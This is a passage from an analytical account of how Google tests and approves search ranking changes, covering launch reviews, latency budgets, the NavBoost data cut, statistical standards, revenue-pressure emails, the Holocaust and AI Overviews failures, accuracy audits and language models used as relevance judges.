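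It is safest to decide that before the results arrive. A team that plans to demote clickbait can write down that it expects clicks to fall, by roughly how much and on which queries. If clicks also fall on queries that had no clickbait to demote, the team can't explain that drop by the demotion. A team that wants to show more maps can agree beforehand to give clicks more weight than ratings, because searchers know whether they want to go somewhere.

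When the two measures disagree unexpectedly, someone has to look at the individual queries, because the totals don't show which measure is wrong. Engineers are more inclined to do this after a loss than after a win. If they only look for mistakes in unfavourable results, they will turn some losses into wins but no wins into losses. Haahr checked the result containing the fertilizer map even though Google's report had already counted it as a win.

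## The launch review

Ratings and clicks sometimes conflict, and a change that pleases both raters and users may still be too slow or too expensive to run. People decide what to do in these cases at the launch review. Google says the reviewers are experienced engineers, data scientists and search analysts, along with legal and privacy experts. It doesn't say how many take part, whether they vote, or whether a lawyer can block a change that the engineers want.

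Nayak's testimony suggests that senior managers make at least some of the decisions. He told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that he was involved in approving the 2017 cut to NavBoost's click history, although he hadn't worked on the change himself. Besides the test results, reviewers weigh capacity, latency (delay) and complexity. When a government lawyer asked whether this simply meant money, Nayak replied that Google thinks in terms of capacity, not cost, but he accepted that money must limit capacity somehow.

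### What goes into a launch report

No complete launch report is public, but parts of a few are known. The NavBoost report includes an overview and a list of the types of experiment. The DeepRank report includes sample queries with the results before and after the change, including the search about collecting someone else's medicine. Olivier shows a slide from an earlier leak, in which a team proposing a change gives its internal test results and the processing, bandwidth and storage the change would need.

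A reviewer therefore sees average scores, some examples and the cost of the change. The examples show what kind of mistake the change corrects or introduces, which an average can't. But a reviewer should ask who chose them, because hand-picked queries have the problem Huffman described.

### Small delays that add up

For years, Google sent each launch to a person whom Nayak called a "latency tzar". This person worked out how much delay the launch would add and encouraged the team to reduce it. But they "couldn't really stop the launch", because Google put quality first, and latency gradually increased as a result.

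By June 2017, Google's staff had found that Bing's results reached mobile browsers about 300 milliseconds sooner than Google's. In one of the worst cases, the query "San Diego to LAX train" took 3.69 seconds on Google and 0.57 on Bing, though Nayak thought a bug was probably to blame. Google set up a programme called Folly, short for Friends of Low Latency, to cut the average delay by the same 300 milliseconds. In an internal presentation, staff complained that Google raised urgent concerns about latency every couple of years but kept returning to the same position.

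Nayak blamed the way Google divides its work. Many teams add images and features to the results page, and each team focuses on improving its own part. No sensible reviewer would reject a useful feature for adding 5 milliseconds, but 60 such launches add 300. In Buscher's three experiments, too, each change looked harmless, but together the changes reduced daily use.

Google later gave each team a latency budget. This gives teams a reason to make something faster before they add something slow, and people at the review don't have to argue over 5 milliseconds. Nayak said the budgets seemed to be working better, but he didn't know whether Google had ever caught up with Bing.

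### The NavBoost decision

NavBoost keeps separate click data for phones and computers and for different places. In 2017 a team proposed keeping 13 months of the data instead of 18. Nayak described the reduction as about a third, although five months out of 18 is about 28%.

Nobody could be sure beforehand whether this would make the results worse. Long-tail queries, which people ask only rarely, seemed most at risk. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that they have few clicks or none, and that random clicks matter more when there are few of them. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of clicks, so keeping 13 months instead of 18 increases it by:

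√(18 / 13) − 1 ≈ 18%

The error is tiny either way for a query with 18,000 clicks, but an 18% increase might change which page comes first for a query with 18 clicks split between phones and computers and among several places.

But losing old clicks could also help. Old pages have had years to collect clicks, while new pages start with none, and Nayak said Google has to compensate for the staleness that clicks create. Old clicks are still useful for some searches, such as turkey recipes. Thirteen months includes every annual event at least once, so NavBoost would still have last year's clicks at Thanksgiving.

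The team ran three tests, which the lawyer went through with Nayak.

| Test | How it worked | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | Google evaluated results for a random sample of searches, probably using raters' scores | The effect on Search as a whole |
| Side-by-side, listed as "impact to traffic" | Raters compared the old and new results, probably for searches that the change affected | Whether people would notice the difference where there was one |
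| Live, with interleaving | Users saw one list that mixed both versions' results | Which version's results people clicked |

The tests found no meaningful change in quality, so the case for the cut was faster experimentation. Nayak explained that engineers who change a system like this have to wait while it is rebuilt from the data. With less data to process, they could try more ideas. Google approved the cut, and *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), the US Department of Justice's notes on a call during the later stage of the case, still gives NavBoost's history as 13 months.

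The government's lawyer called this a big decision. Nayak answered that "in the scheme of things, it wasn't so important". Each description suited that side's case about how much Google depends on clicks. The launch report would help settle the matter, but it is confidential. Nayak gave no figures for the three tests, so outsiders can't check how large a loss Google would have considered meaningful.

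### "Better" and "no worse"

Google approved the NavBoost cut because it did not make results worse, although Google promises on its public page to launch only changes shown to make things better. On the same page, Google calls its 2023 launches "improvements to Search", a label that would presumably cover a change like this one.

The two standards need different evidence. Suppose *d* is the measured change in the IS score, *SE* is its standard error and *m* is the largest loss that Google would accept. At the usual level of confidence:

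Shown to be better: *d* − 1.96 × *SE* > 0

Shown to be no worse: *d* − 1.96 × *SE* > −*m*

The table applies both rules to four invented changes, with *m* set at 0.05 points.

| Change | Measured effect | Standard error | Likely range | Shown to be better? | Shown to be no worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.06 | 0.02 | +0.02 to +0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.04 to +0.04 | No | Yes |
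| C | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.20 to +0.20 | No | No |
| D | −0.03 | 0.005 | −0.04 to −0.02 | No | Yes |

Changes B and C have the same measured effect, and neither test found a significant difference. But C's test was so imprecise that it could have missed a loss of 0.2 points, two-fifths of what Google would lose by removing Wikipedia. If reviewers accept "no significant difference" as proof that a change is harmless, a team can get a bad change approved by running a small test. A small test doesn't help a team that has to show an improvement, because it makes the improvement harder to prove. Reviewers who use the looser standard therefore need to set *m* before the test and require a test precise enough to detect a loss of that size.

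Change D definitely makes results worse, but by less than the limit. One such launch may be acceptable in exchange for a faster system. Twenty of them would lower quality by 0.6 points, more than losing Wikipedia would, even though each would have passed. A budget for the total loss across launches would prevent this, just as a latency budget keeps small delays from adding up.

Google has good reasons to approve some changes that are simply no worse for users. Engineers have to replace old code, remove signals that no longer help and free up computers for other work, and users later benefit from the experiments this makes possible. But if a change only has to be no worse for users, the reason to launch it must be something other than their interests, and that reason may be harder to defend publicly than saving computing time.

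### Two meetings on film

Google has released footage of two launch meetings. The first, from 2011, covered spelling correction for long queries. The second covered DeepRank and appears in Google's 2020 documentary. Olivier recommends this ten-minute segment because it shows the pressure teams are under until the final approval, and says that rejection appears to be common.

Average scores leave some questions about both changes unanswered. Most long queries are rare, so there are few past clicks to show whether a correction helped. A wrong correction can also be worse than none, because the person gets results for something they didn't search for. Nayak, who once managed the spelling team, gave an example of a cautious approach. People used to search for "NBC survivor", although the programme *Survivor* was on CBS. Google ran a second search with the right channel and inserted those results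 with a label, so that anyone who meant NBC still had the original ones. A reviewer could not tell from an average score whether the team had considered this option.

DeepRank improved ranking more than any other change since RankBrain, by Nayak's account, so reviewers can't have had much doubt about its average effect. They had more reason to worry about its cost and about failures that nobody could explain.

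The films come closest to showing the review directly, but Google chose which meetings to show. Its standards would be clearest in meetings where reviewers rejected a change despite good numbers, or where raters and users disagreed and someone had to overrule one group.

### Why Google kept ranking out of a "black box"

In a 2019 presentation, Google's staff wrote that the company was not turning ranking over entirely to deep learning systems such as DeepRank, because deep learning was "still a black box". They also mentioned "various protections to limit model". Asked about this in court, Nayak said it would be risky for any company to let such a system control the whole ranking, because that "makes it very hard to control".

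The argument is that engineers will still need to repair some bad results after a launch, even if raters and live experiments show that the new model is better on average. With separate signals, they can adjust the one responsible. If one large network produces the whole ranking, they may have to retrain it, which can change the results for every other query, and then repeat all the tests. Reviewers also find it harder to predict where such a model will fail. Nayak was confident that DeepRank had learned something about language and the world, but said he would be "hard-pressed" to state exactly what.

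Google's engineers have a debugging tool, which Nayak demonstrated on the call in January 2025. According to the notes from the US Department of Justice, it lists the ten links for a query with each link's total score and its score on every main signal, and it can compare any two links. Here is an invented comparison for the query about collecting someone's medicine.

| Signal | Health department's page | Anonymous forum post |
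|---|---|---|
| Words and links | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Page quality | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Past clicks | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| DeepRank | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Total | 6.0 | 6.9 |

The forum post wins, and the engineer can see that DeepRank contributes more to its lead than any other signal. If Google capped DeepRank's contribution at 1.2 points per page, the health department's page would win by 6.0 to 5.8. But the cap would also stop DeepRank from promoting pages that deserve a high score, so this control can reduce quality. The control is also incomplete, because the table doesn't explain why DeepRank scored the forum post so highly. Nayak claimed only "a modicum of control", which seems about right. Google has not disclosed its actual protections.

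### As language models take a larger part

Nayak said that by 2023 DeepRank was taking over more of RankBrain's work. Google had also used MUM, a language model with about a thousand times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as BERT, in some 90 launches in a year. In one of these, MUM helped recognise searches by people who might be suicidal, so Google could show them a helpline. It doubled the coverage in seven languages. The system also has to ignore queries such as "Suicide Girls", which is just a name. It was trained without click data, and clicks would be a poor way to judge it, because a person in crisis may call the number without clicking anything. Reviewers of such a launch have to decide how many false alarms to accept to reach one more person who needs help.

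MUM supplied parts of many systems but did not take over the ranking. Nayak had written in 2021 that none of Google's search systems relied wholly on a single large model, and he told the court this was still true. According to the notes of the 2025 call, Google's engineers had found that they could break down DeepRank's output into signals resembling the traditional ones, and that combining the two kinds gave better results. This is another reason to keep the signals separate, since making the model easier to understand apparently also improved the ranking in this case.

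According to the same notes, Google was rethinking its search system "from the ground-up", with language models taking a larger part in finding pages, ranking them and displaying the results. If a single model does all three, the debugging table will have fewer rows, so reviewers will depend more on test results and will need to look closely at the kinds of query on which the model does badly. For example, the notes describe RankEmbed, one of Google's existing models, as extremely fast and good on common queries but capable of performing poorly on rare ones. An average that gives common queries most of the weight could hide that weakness. Google has not said whether it has changed its launch reviews to deal with this.

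### When revenue fell short

In 2019, Google advertising executives pressed for changes to raise revenue. On February 5, Jerry Dischler, a vice president for advertising, and a colleague declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because revenue from Search was below forecast. Darin Fisher, who worked on the Chrome browser, forwarded their message to Gomes, the head of Search. In it, they listed slow query growth and the timing of "revenue launches" among the causes (Fisher, 2019, *Fwd: CONFIDENTIAL: search revenue code yellow*). These launches seem to have been the advertising side's own, and releasing them in February was the top priority. Dischler and his colleague asked the recipients to keep the message within a small group, because Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue.

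The next morning, Gomes (2019), in *Re: Getting ridiculous*, told two colleagues that the search team was "getting too close to the money". He would help investigate why people were searching less, but not help with lost revenue. One of the colleagues, Shashi Thakur, had already pointed out that a target for queries conflicts with helping people finish tasks faster. Gomes had also noticed that many of the advertising team's adjustments aimed to raise revenue while leaving users no worse off. He found this "a bit strange" as an approach to unpaid results. A "no worse" standard allows a team to choose among changes that users barely notice by how much revenue they raise.

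Google was still short of queries after the code yellow ended in March. According to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023), Gomes wrote in a draft that Google could easily raise the number of queries by harming users, such as by turning off spelling correction. He testified that Google would never have done this and that he never sent the draft to the head of advertising, Prabhakar Raghavan, whose complaint had annoyed him. The two men met and agreed to replace the query count with a measure based on groups of queries.

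Dischler (2019) made the most direct request on May 3. In *Re: Important SQV Update*, he told the managers of Chrome and Search that the company would miss its quarterly target without more queries. He said the search team was helping to speed up the launch of a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive", and asked, "Are there other ranking tweaks we can push out very quickly?"

Dischler was probably asking for changes to the suggestions in Chrome's address bar, though the question on its own looks like a request to alter Google's search results for money. Most of the thread is about the address bar, which offers both websites and searches as people type. Chrome had launched a change there seven months earlier that reduced the number of searches, and the managers were discussing "search ranking" in that list of suggestions, including ways to move searches closer to the top. The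 mobile layout, however, did belong to Search.

Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, resisted undoing the earlier change. He argued that undoing it would be worse for users, some of whom had noticed the old version in an experiment and reported it as a bug. But he also wrote that his team probably wouldn't have launched the change until it could offset the lost queries with gains elsewhere. He promised to bring the results of the new ranking experiments "for approval first" to the group, which included Dischler and Raghavan. For these changes to Chrome, at least, advertising executives were part of the approval process. Google does not mention such a role in its public description of the reviewers for Search.

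Google's public position was that none of this affected the results. Two weeks before Dischler's email, Sullivan said that Search was "completely separate from ads" (Search Engine Roundtable, 2019). Search Engine Land's *Google Ads, Search and Chrome bosses discussed to boost ad revenue* quotes Mueller as saying in 2015 that there was a "very, very strong firewall" between the two sides. When the Dischler email became public in 2023, Google replied to Search Engine Land by defending its advertising auctions. In response to the Gomes emails, Google spokesperson Peter Schottenfels said in a statement quoted by The Star that the company's advertising systems and the ads shown for a query do not affect the unpaid results.

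*In Response To Google*, published by Where's Your Ed At, dismisses this as semantics because the emails show that finance and advertising staff influenced the search team. Both claims can be true. Google may well keep advertising data out of its ranking formula, and nothing in these emails shows that it launched a change to web results without the usual tests. But Schottenfels's statement doesn't cover which projects the search team works on, how soon they launch or how the page is laid out. The emails show pressure on all three, and Gomes objected because he thought the pressure had already gone too far.

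### Notice and appeals from outside

Website owners don't take part in the launch review, and for most of Google's history they learned about a change when their traffic changed. On November 24, 2026, Google published new documentation on how it handles significant ranking updates. *Google releases new search ranking transparency hub* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the documentation covers the ranking systems, the timing of advance notice and structured ways to send feedback. The same day, Google gave advance notice of its December core update, a broad change to its ranking systems. *Google Documents Advance Notice For Significant Ranking Updates* (Southern, 2026) adds that website owners in the UK have a new way to appeal. The appeal process probably follows from the rules that the Competition and Markets Authority was considering in February.

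Advance notice helps a business prepare for a change and recognise the cause if it loses visitors. But the business still has no say in whether the change launches, and most of the several thousand launches a year are presumably too small to qualify for notice. An appeal could do more, because businesses could use it to raise the harm they suffer, which Google's tests were never designed to measure. Whoever hears the appeal will need more evidence than a fall in traffic, since every ranking change moves some pages down, including the changes that help searchers most.

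## Failures that passed the tests

People may not notice when a search engine gives them a false answer, though a business will notice if it loses visitors. Google's tests can also miss false answers. Two such failures became famous, in December 2016 and May 2024.

### A rare question about the Holocaust

In December 2016, The Guardian reported that people who asked Google whether the Holocaust happened got a page from the neo-Nazi site Stormfront as their first result. The page offered ten reasons why the Holocaust didn't happen. Bradshaw's *Disinformation optimised* (2019) reported that the third result came from another neo-Nazi site and that the fifth, seventh and ninth were similar propaganda. Few people saw these results. Search Engine Land's *Official*, which Sullivan wrote when he was still a journalist, put the query at about 300 of Google's 5.5 billion daily searches.

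A rater who judged only relevance could have given the denial page a good rating, because it answers the exact question the person typed. Content farms had exploited the same weakness a few years earlier. In Search Engine Land's *Google's top results for 'Did the Holocaust happen' now expunged*, Sullivan argued that the page was still relevant, at least for people who want to know what deniers say so they can answer them. He objected to it ranking above reliable pages.

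Clicks may also have helped the page. Sullivan suggested that many people who typed this question already leaned towards denial. Suppose 100 of the 300 daily searchers did and all clicked the Stormfront page, while the other 200 spread their clicks evenly over five reliable pages. The Stormfront page would get 100 clicks a day and each reliable page only 40, although two-thirds of the searchers preferred a reliable page. Google said at the time that clicks did not directly move pages in this way. Nayak's later testimony about NavBoost makes that hard to accept, but it doesn't show that clicks lifted this page.

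Google's tests are also badly suited to finding existing faults. If the current ranking and a proposed one both put the denial page first, the query gets the same score in both. It is not known whether any launch moved the page to the top.

### Project Owl

Google's leaders had faced a similar problem in 2004. Fortune (2016) recalled that anti-Semitic results had appalled co-founder Sergey Brin, but that he didn't want to impose his own views on the ranking. Google ran advertisements explaining the results instead. Google had therefore partly chosen not to consider whether pages were true when ranking them.

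This time Google changed the ranking within about ten days. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's page moved to the top, but for several days the denial page kept returning to first or second place. The denial page had dropped to the second page of results by December 24, but on December 27 it was back on the first, below the museum. It is hard to know how much of this Google caused, because news stories about the scandal had entered the results, advertisements for the museum had appeared, and a search marketer had built a new site to compete with the deniers.

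Google responded more broadly in the spring of 2017 with Project Owl. It revised the rater guidelines to include more detailed examples of low-quality pages, such as those containing hoaxes, misleading information or unsupported conspiracy theories. In April, Gomes announced that Google had also adjusted its ranking signals to favour more authoritative pages. He wrote that about 0.25% of daily queries had been returning offensive or clearly misleading content.

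This percentage helps test a common explanation of the failure, that a measure can't detect what its specification leaves out. The Holocaust query was so rare that a random sample of 15,000 searches had about one chance in 1,200 of including it, so better guidelines probably wouldn't have exposed that one result. But 0.25% of 15,000 is about 38 queries. If Google's sample was typical, raters were already seeing dozens of results with the same kind of fault, and their ratings apparently didn't alert Google to the problem.

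Once the guidelines describe the fault, the same sample can also show whether a repair works. A change that improved those 38 queries by 40 points each would raise the IS score by about 0.1 points, which a test on reused ratings could detect easily. The explanation therefore seems mostly right, although raters had been judging page quality for years by 2016, and a careful one might have marked the page down without the new examples. When an instruction is vague, only some raters will catch the fault.

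Writing a better specification wasn't simple either. A search for "Michael Jordan" should probably return several kinds of page, since more than one person has that name, but a rule that rewarded variety for every query would help Holocaust deniers. According to the US Department of Justice's notes, Nayak contrasted the "Michael Jordan" query with the Holocaust question in 2025 to show that search engines must treat variety with care.

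Bradshaw provides the best outside evidence that Google's changes had an effect. She tracked 29 American sites that published conspiracy theories or extremely partisan stories presented as news. From August 2017, these sites appeared in Google's results for far fewer search terms, while eight large news organisations saw no substantial drop. After almost a year, the leading sites had regained some of their visibility. The fall began four months after Project Owl, and Google made other changes in between, so she can't attribute it to any single change. Most of the traffic to these sites came from people who searched for them by name, and changing the guidelines probably wouldn't stop that.

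### Rocks and glue

In May 2024, Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Within about two weeks, people were sharing answers that recommended eating rocks and using glue to stick cheese to pizza. Many of the screenshots were fake, but these two answers were real. *Google's AI search setback*, in Platformer, confirmed the advice to eat one to three rocks a day and traced it to The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

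According to its own account, *AI Overviews*, Google had tested the feature on samples of typical queries and on a share of live traffic, and had red-teamed it, meaning that people deliberately tried to make it fail. Google gave no sample sizes and didn't say who judged the answers, though it normally uses raters. The only result it shared was that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that Google displays above the other results.

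According to Google, the rocks answer had two causes. Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so the question was unlikely to be in a sample of typical queries. There was also hardly any serious writing on the subject, and the system summarised the satirical article, which a geological software company had republished on its website. The glue advice came from a joke post on a discussion forum. In a few other cases, the system misread a correct page.

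Google had designed overviews to show only information that top web results support. The rocks answer met this requirement because its source did recommend eating rocks, so a tester who compared the summary with the source would have found nothing wrong. The format made the mistake worse by showing only the advice. Readers would probably have recognised the joke if they had opened the article.

The launch also changed what people searched for. Google noticed nonsensical new searches that seemed designed to produce errors, and said that nothing compares with having millions of people use a feature. That is true, but it is also why companies use red-teaming. Since the public found such failures within days, Google's testers had probably not tried enough strange questions, or had mainly looked for other kinds of harm.

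Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and forum posts, and stopped showing overviews for some queries where they weren't helping. It also tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions. These changes apply to whole groups of queries, which is more useful than correcting only the answer about rocks.

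In the same post, Google reported a policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. Violations are harmful, obscene or similarly unacceptable content, not factual errors such as the wrong year for a battle. A query typed a million times counts once. The figure also covers only the violations that Google found, and Google didn't explain how it looked for them.

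### How accurate AI Overviews are now

Researchers have since measured errors in several ways. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) covers questions about pregnancy and baby care. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test that the AI company Oumi ran for The New York Times. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) uses answers collected from popular searches. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) uses health questions for which doctors had written marking criteria.

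| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1,508 real queries on pregnancy and baby care | People judged the answers | 97% were relevant, but only 11% included a medical safeguard |
| Webb | 1,609 overviews for hard factual questions, early 2026 | Language-model judges compared them with known answers and cited sources | 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported |
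| Xu and colleagues | 7,583 overviews from 55,393 popular queries, March and April 2026 | A language-model judge compared 98,020 claims with the cited pages | The pages didn't properly support 11% of claims, and contradicted 2.7% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,474 overviews for health questions, September 2026 | A language-model judge applied the doctors' criteria | Where doctors had named an error to avoid, 22% of overviews made one |

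None of these percentages is an error rate for Search as a whole. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions with short factual answers, and Google objected that the set contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Both objections are reasonable, but Google's models score about the same on a corrected version of the set. About half of the popular queries Xu and colleagues collected were about sport. The health questions came from a test for chatbots and averaged 44 words, far longer than most searches.

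Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* applied Oumi's 9% error rate to more than 5 trillion searches a year and warned of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The calculation gives about 51 million, but only if every search produces an overview. Xu and colleagues got one for 13.7% of their queries. At that rate, the total would be about 7 million. Even that is probably too high, since most people ask easier questions than those in SimpleQA.

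The comparison over time is more reliable, because Oumi used the same questions both times. Overviews answered 85% of them correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model. However, among the 158 questions that Oumi could compare directly, the share of answers that were correct and fully supported by their sources fell from 52% to 38%. A reviewer would therefore have approved or rejected the new model depending on which of the two measures they saw.

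An overview can be wrong even when the page it cites supports it, as the rocks answer was. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how well it met the doctors' criteria for accuracy and completeness. Xu and colleagues measured only support, and they couldn't read the social media and video pages that some overviews cite. If those pages supported every claim left in doubt, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11% to about 5%.

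The health study also shows, with much better data than was available in 2016, that a judge can miss mistakes it hasn't been told to look for, as Google's raters did before Project Owl. When the judge checked generally for factual errors, 93% of overviews passed. But for many questions, doctors had also named particular mistakes, such as recommending blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. On those questions, 28% of the overviews that had passed the general check made a mistake the doctors had named.

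Hu and colleagues found a similar problem by checking answers by hand. Almost every answer about pregnancy and baby care was relevant, so the answers would have scored very well on relevance, but few reminded parents to see a doctor or gave any other safeguard. When an overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same page, their information was inconsistent in 33% of cases. This casts doubt on Google's comparison of overviews with snippets, because the accuracy of snippets may be a low standard to match.

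### How many failures a clean test allows

Suppose raters check a random sample of queries and find no serious failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* queries contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for *p* gives a formula that statisticians call the rule of three:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

A perfect result on 15,000 queries is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 5,000. At 14 billion searches a day, that would be 2.8 million daily failures.

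| Failure rate | Failures a day | Queries needed to rule it out, if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 2.8 million | 15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 140,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 14,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 7 million | 2,000 | 21 million |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million or higher takes 3 million queries without a failure, or 200 times the sample Nayak described. If one failure turns up, Google can rule out only rates above about 1 in 630,000. Checking 3 million overviews at five minutes each would take 250,000 hours and cost $3.75 million at $15 an hour. Google could afford this for a launch as large as AI Overviews, but not for each of several thousand launches a year.

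The rule also assumes that raters recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only a share *s*, the limit becomes:

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *s*)

If raters catch half of the failures and find none in a sample of 15,000, the sample rules out only failure rates above 1 in 2,500. The share they catch, *s*, is zero when the guidelines don't mention a fault and nobody marks it, and then no sample, however large, can rule out any rate for that fault.

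A two-week live experiment on 0.1% of users would include about 200 million searches, so a failure that happens once in a million searches would occur about 200 times. But nobody reads those 200 results, and they are far too few to affect the average click rate. The Holocaust question would have come up about four times in such a test.

Google can find rare failures with fewer queries by sampling where it expects trouble, as Huffman's team did with synonyms. If all the failures fall within 1% of searches, such as medical questions with few reliable sources, testers who sample only those searches need 30,000 queries instead of 3 million. This works only if Google guesses correctly where the failures are. The sample must also resemble future searches, and a sample of typical queries from before May 2024 would have included few about eating rocks.

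### What incidents can and can't show

One real example is enough to prove that a process has a gap. In May 2024, Google gave absurd and dangerous advice despite evaluations on typical queries, a live test and red-teaming. Incidents also show what kind of gap exists, which helped Google write better guidelines in 2017 and restrict its use of satire in 2024.

Public failures don't show how often the process fails. A company that considered 100 harmful changes and stopped 98 would have two public failures, and so would a company that considered two and stopped neither. From the outside, they would look equally careful. Most of Google's launches attracted no attention, and a few of them may have done harm that nobody noticed. The tests also stopped an unknown number of harmful proposals. The synonym change is known only because Huffman chose to write about it.

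Strange or alarming errors also get more publicity than small ones. In its test, Oumi found an overview that said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986. People are unlikely to share a screenshot of that, though small errors are probably far more common than advice to eat rocks. Some of the most alarming screenshots from 2024, about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars, showed answers that Google says it never gave.

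Which failures are found depends largely on who is looking and where. After The Guardian's report, other journalists searched Google for more offensive results and found them. Sullivan asked Bing a slightly different question, whether the Holocaust was a hoax, and the first result was a page claiming that it was. Someone who read only the news about Google might have thought Bing had solved the problem.

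Organised tests have some of the same weaknesses when the testers choose searches likely to cause trouble. *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated Google's AI search features an "Unacceptable Risk" for children after more than 2,600 searches from child accounts. Google disputed the report. The searches can show that harmful answers reach children's accounts, but estimating how often this happens would require knowing how often children make the same searches.

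A single failure can harm the person it affects, even when the average error rate is low. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, reports a ruling that held Google legally responsible for what its overviews stated.

To estimate how often bad changes get through, researchers would need to take a random sample of launches and rejected proposals and check later how each one turned out. Google could draw the sample from its own launch reports, and a holdout group would help it measure the harm from the changes it released. To check the rejected proposals, it would have to release a few to a small share of users, which is hard to justify when the tests suggest they would do harm.

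## Experiments on people and language models as judges

A fault gets past both raters and live users when neither group can recognise it. Researchers have studied how often this happens by giving the same material to different judges and comparing their verdicts. The judges include people and language models, which companies increasingly use instead of raters because they are cheap and fast.

Many of these studies report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

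κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *a* is the share of items on which two judges agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each judge calls half of all pages relevant, they would agree on 50% of pages by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is 0.6.

### Language models in place of search raters

Microsoft has used language models alongside expert human raters for most of Bing's tests on stored queries since late 2022. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company checked that this was safe.

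In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4 judged 3,000 pairs of queries and documents from an old academic collection, using 32 sets of instructions. The expert who wrote each query had already judged the documents. Kappa between the model and the experts ranged from 0.20 with the worst instructions to 0.64 with the best. For comparison, two groups of trained people who judged similar documents in the 1990s had a kappa of 0.52.

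The effects of the instructions were hard to predict. Asking the model to score a document's topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall score raised kappa by 0.21 on average. Telling it that it was a "search quality rater", Google's own term, lowered kappa by 0.04. The team then reworded the best instructions 42 times without changing their meaning, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. They could not tell which versions would do well by reading them. But a version that did best on half of the documents nearly always beat the original on the other half, so a company can find good instructions by trial if it has reliable human judgments to test them against.

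Bing's test used a better standard, the preferences of the searchers themselves. Employees, contractors and members of the public labelled results for their own searches, which gave Microsoft about 2.5 million pairs of results with a known preference. The table shows how well other judges predicted those preferences, compared with Bing's typical paid raters.

| Judge | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
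| Microsoft employees | 24% higher | 8 times as much |
| Best trained raters | 19% higher | 5 times as much |
| GPT-4 | 28% higher | One-twentieth |

This is strong evidence on what the searcher wanted, the question raters find hardest, but weaker evidence on whether a page is true. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable results can sway searchers, and a model chosen because it agrees with searchers may make the same mistakes. Microsoft therefore asks trained people to re-judge a sample of the model's labels every week. Large shifts are rare, and when the model and the people disagree, the model is right about as often as they are.

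### Good at sorting the field, worse at the top

The Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, is a yearly contest in which research teams run their search systems on the same queries. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises it and pays assessors to judge the results, which typically takes six people two to four weeks. In 2024 the organisers also had a language model judge everything, using UMBRELA, an open-source copy of Bing's method.

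Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared the two sets of judgments on 77 entries from 19 teams. They measured how similarly people and the model ranked the entries with Kendall's tau, which is based on pairs of entries:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau was 0.89, which means that the model's judgments and people's judgments favored different entries in only about one pair in 18. Tau averaged just 0.55 on single queries, so many of the model's errors must have cancelled out over the 27 queries that people had judged in full. The study concluded that the model could replace human assessors in contests like this one.

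The human judgments weren't perfect either. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. The model graded it irrelevant, and the researchers agreed with the model's grade.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that a contest includes some poor entries that any judge can place near the bottom. Among the 20 best entries, tau fell to 0.51, and the two methods disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. Some of that disagreement is chance, because there were only 27 queries. But a launch decision is much more like comparing the best entries than comparing all of them, because an engineer compares a good ranking with a slightly different good ranking.

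Agreement between models and people on single pages has remained modest. *TRUE* (2025), which tested a more structured way of instructing the model, reports a kappa with human labels mostly between 0.20 and 0.45. In 2025, TREC ran a separate contest in relevance judging, with queries several sentences long. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.30 to 0.34 for the best automated judges.

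Whether model judges are good enough also depends on how their labels are combined. *NormasTCU* (2026) tested model judges on a specialised collection in Brazilian Portuguese. It found them usable for measures that, like Google's IS score, give the most weight to the top results, but inadequate for measures that only count the relevant results in the top ten.

There is also no fixed correction for a model's errors. UMBRELA was more lenient than TREC's assessors, while the version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's experiment labeled more documents irrelevant than the experts did.

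### Circularity

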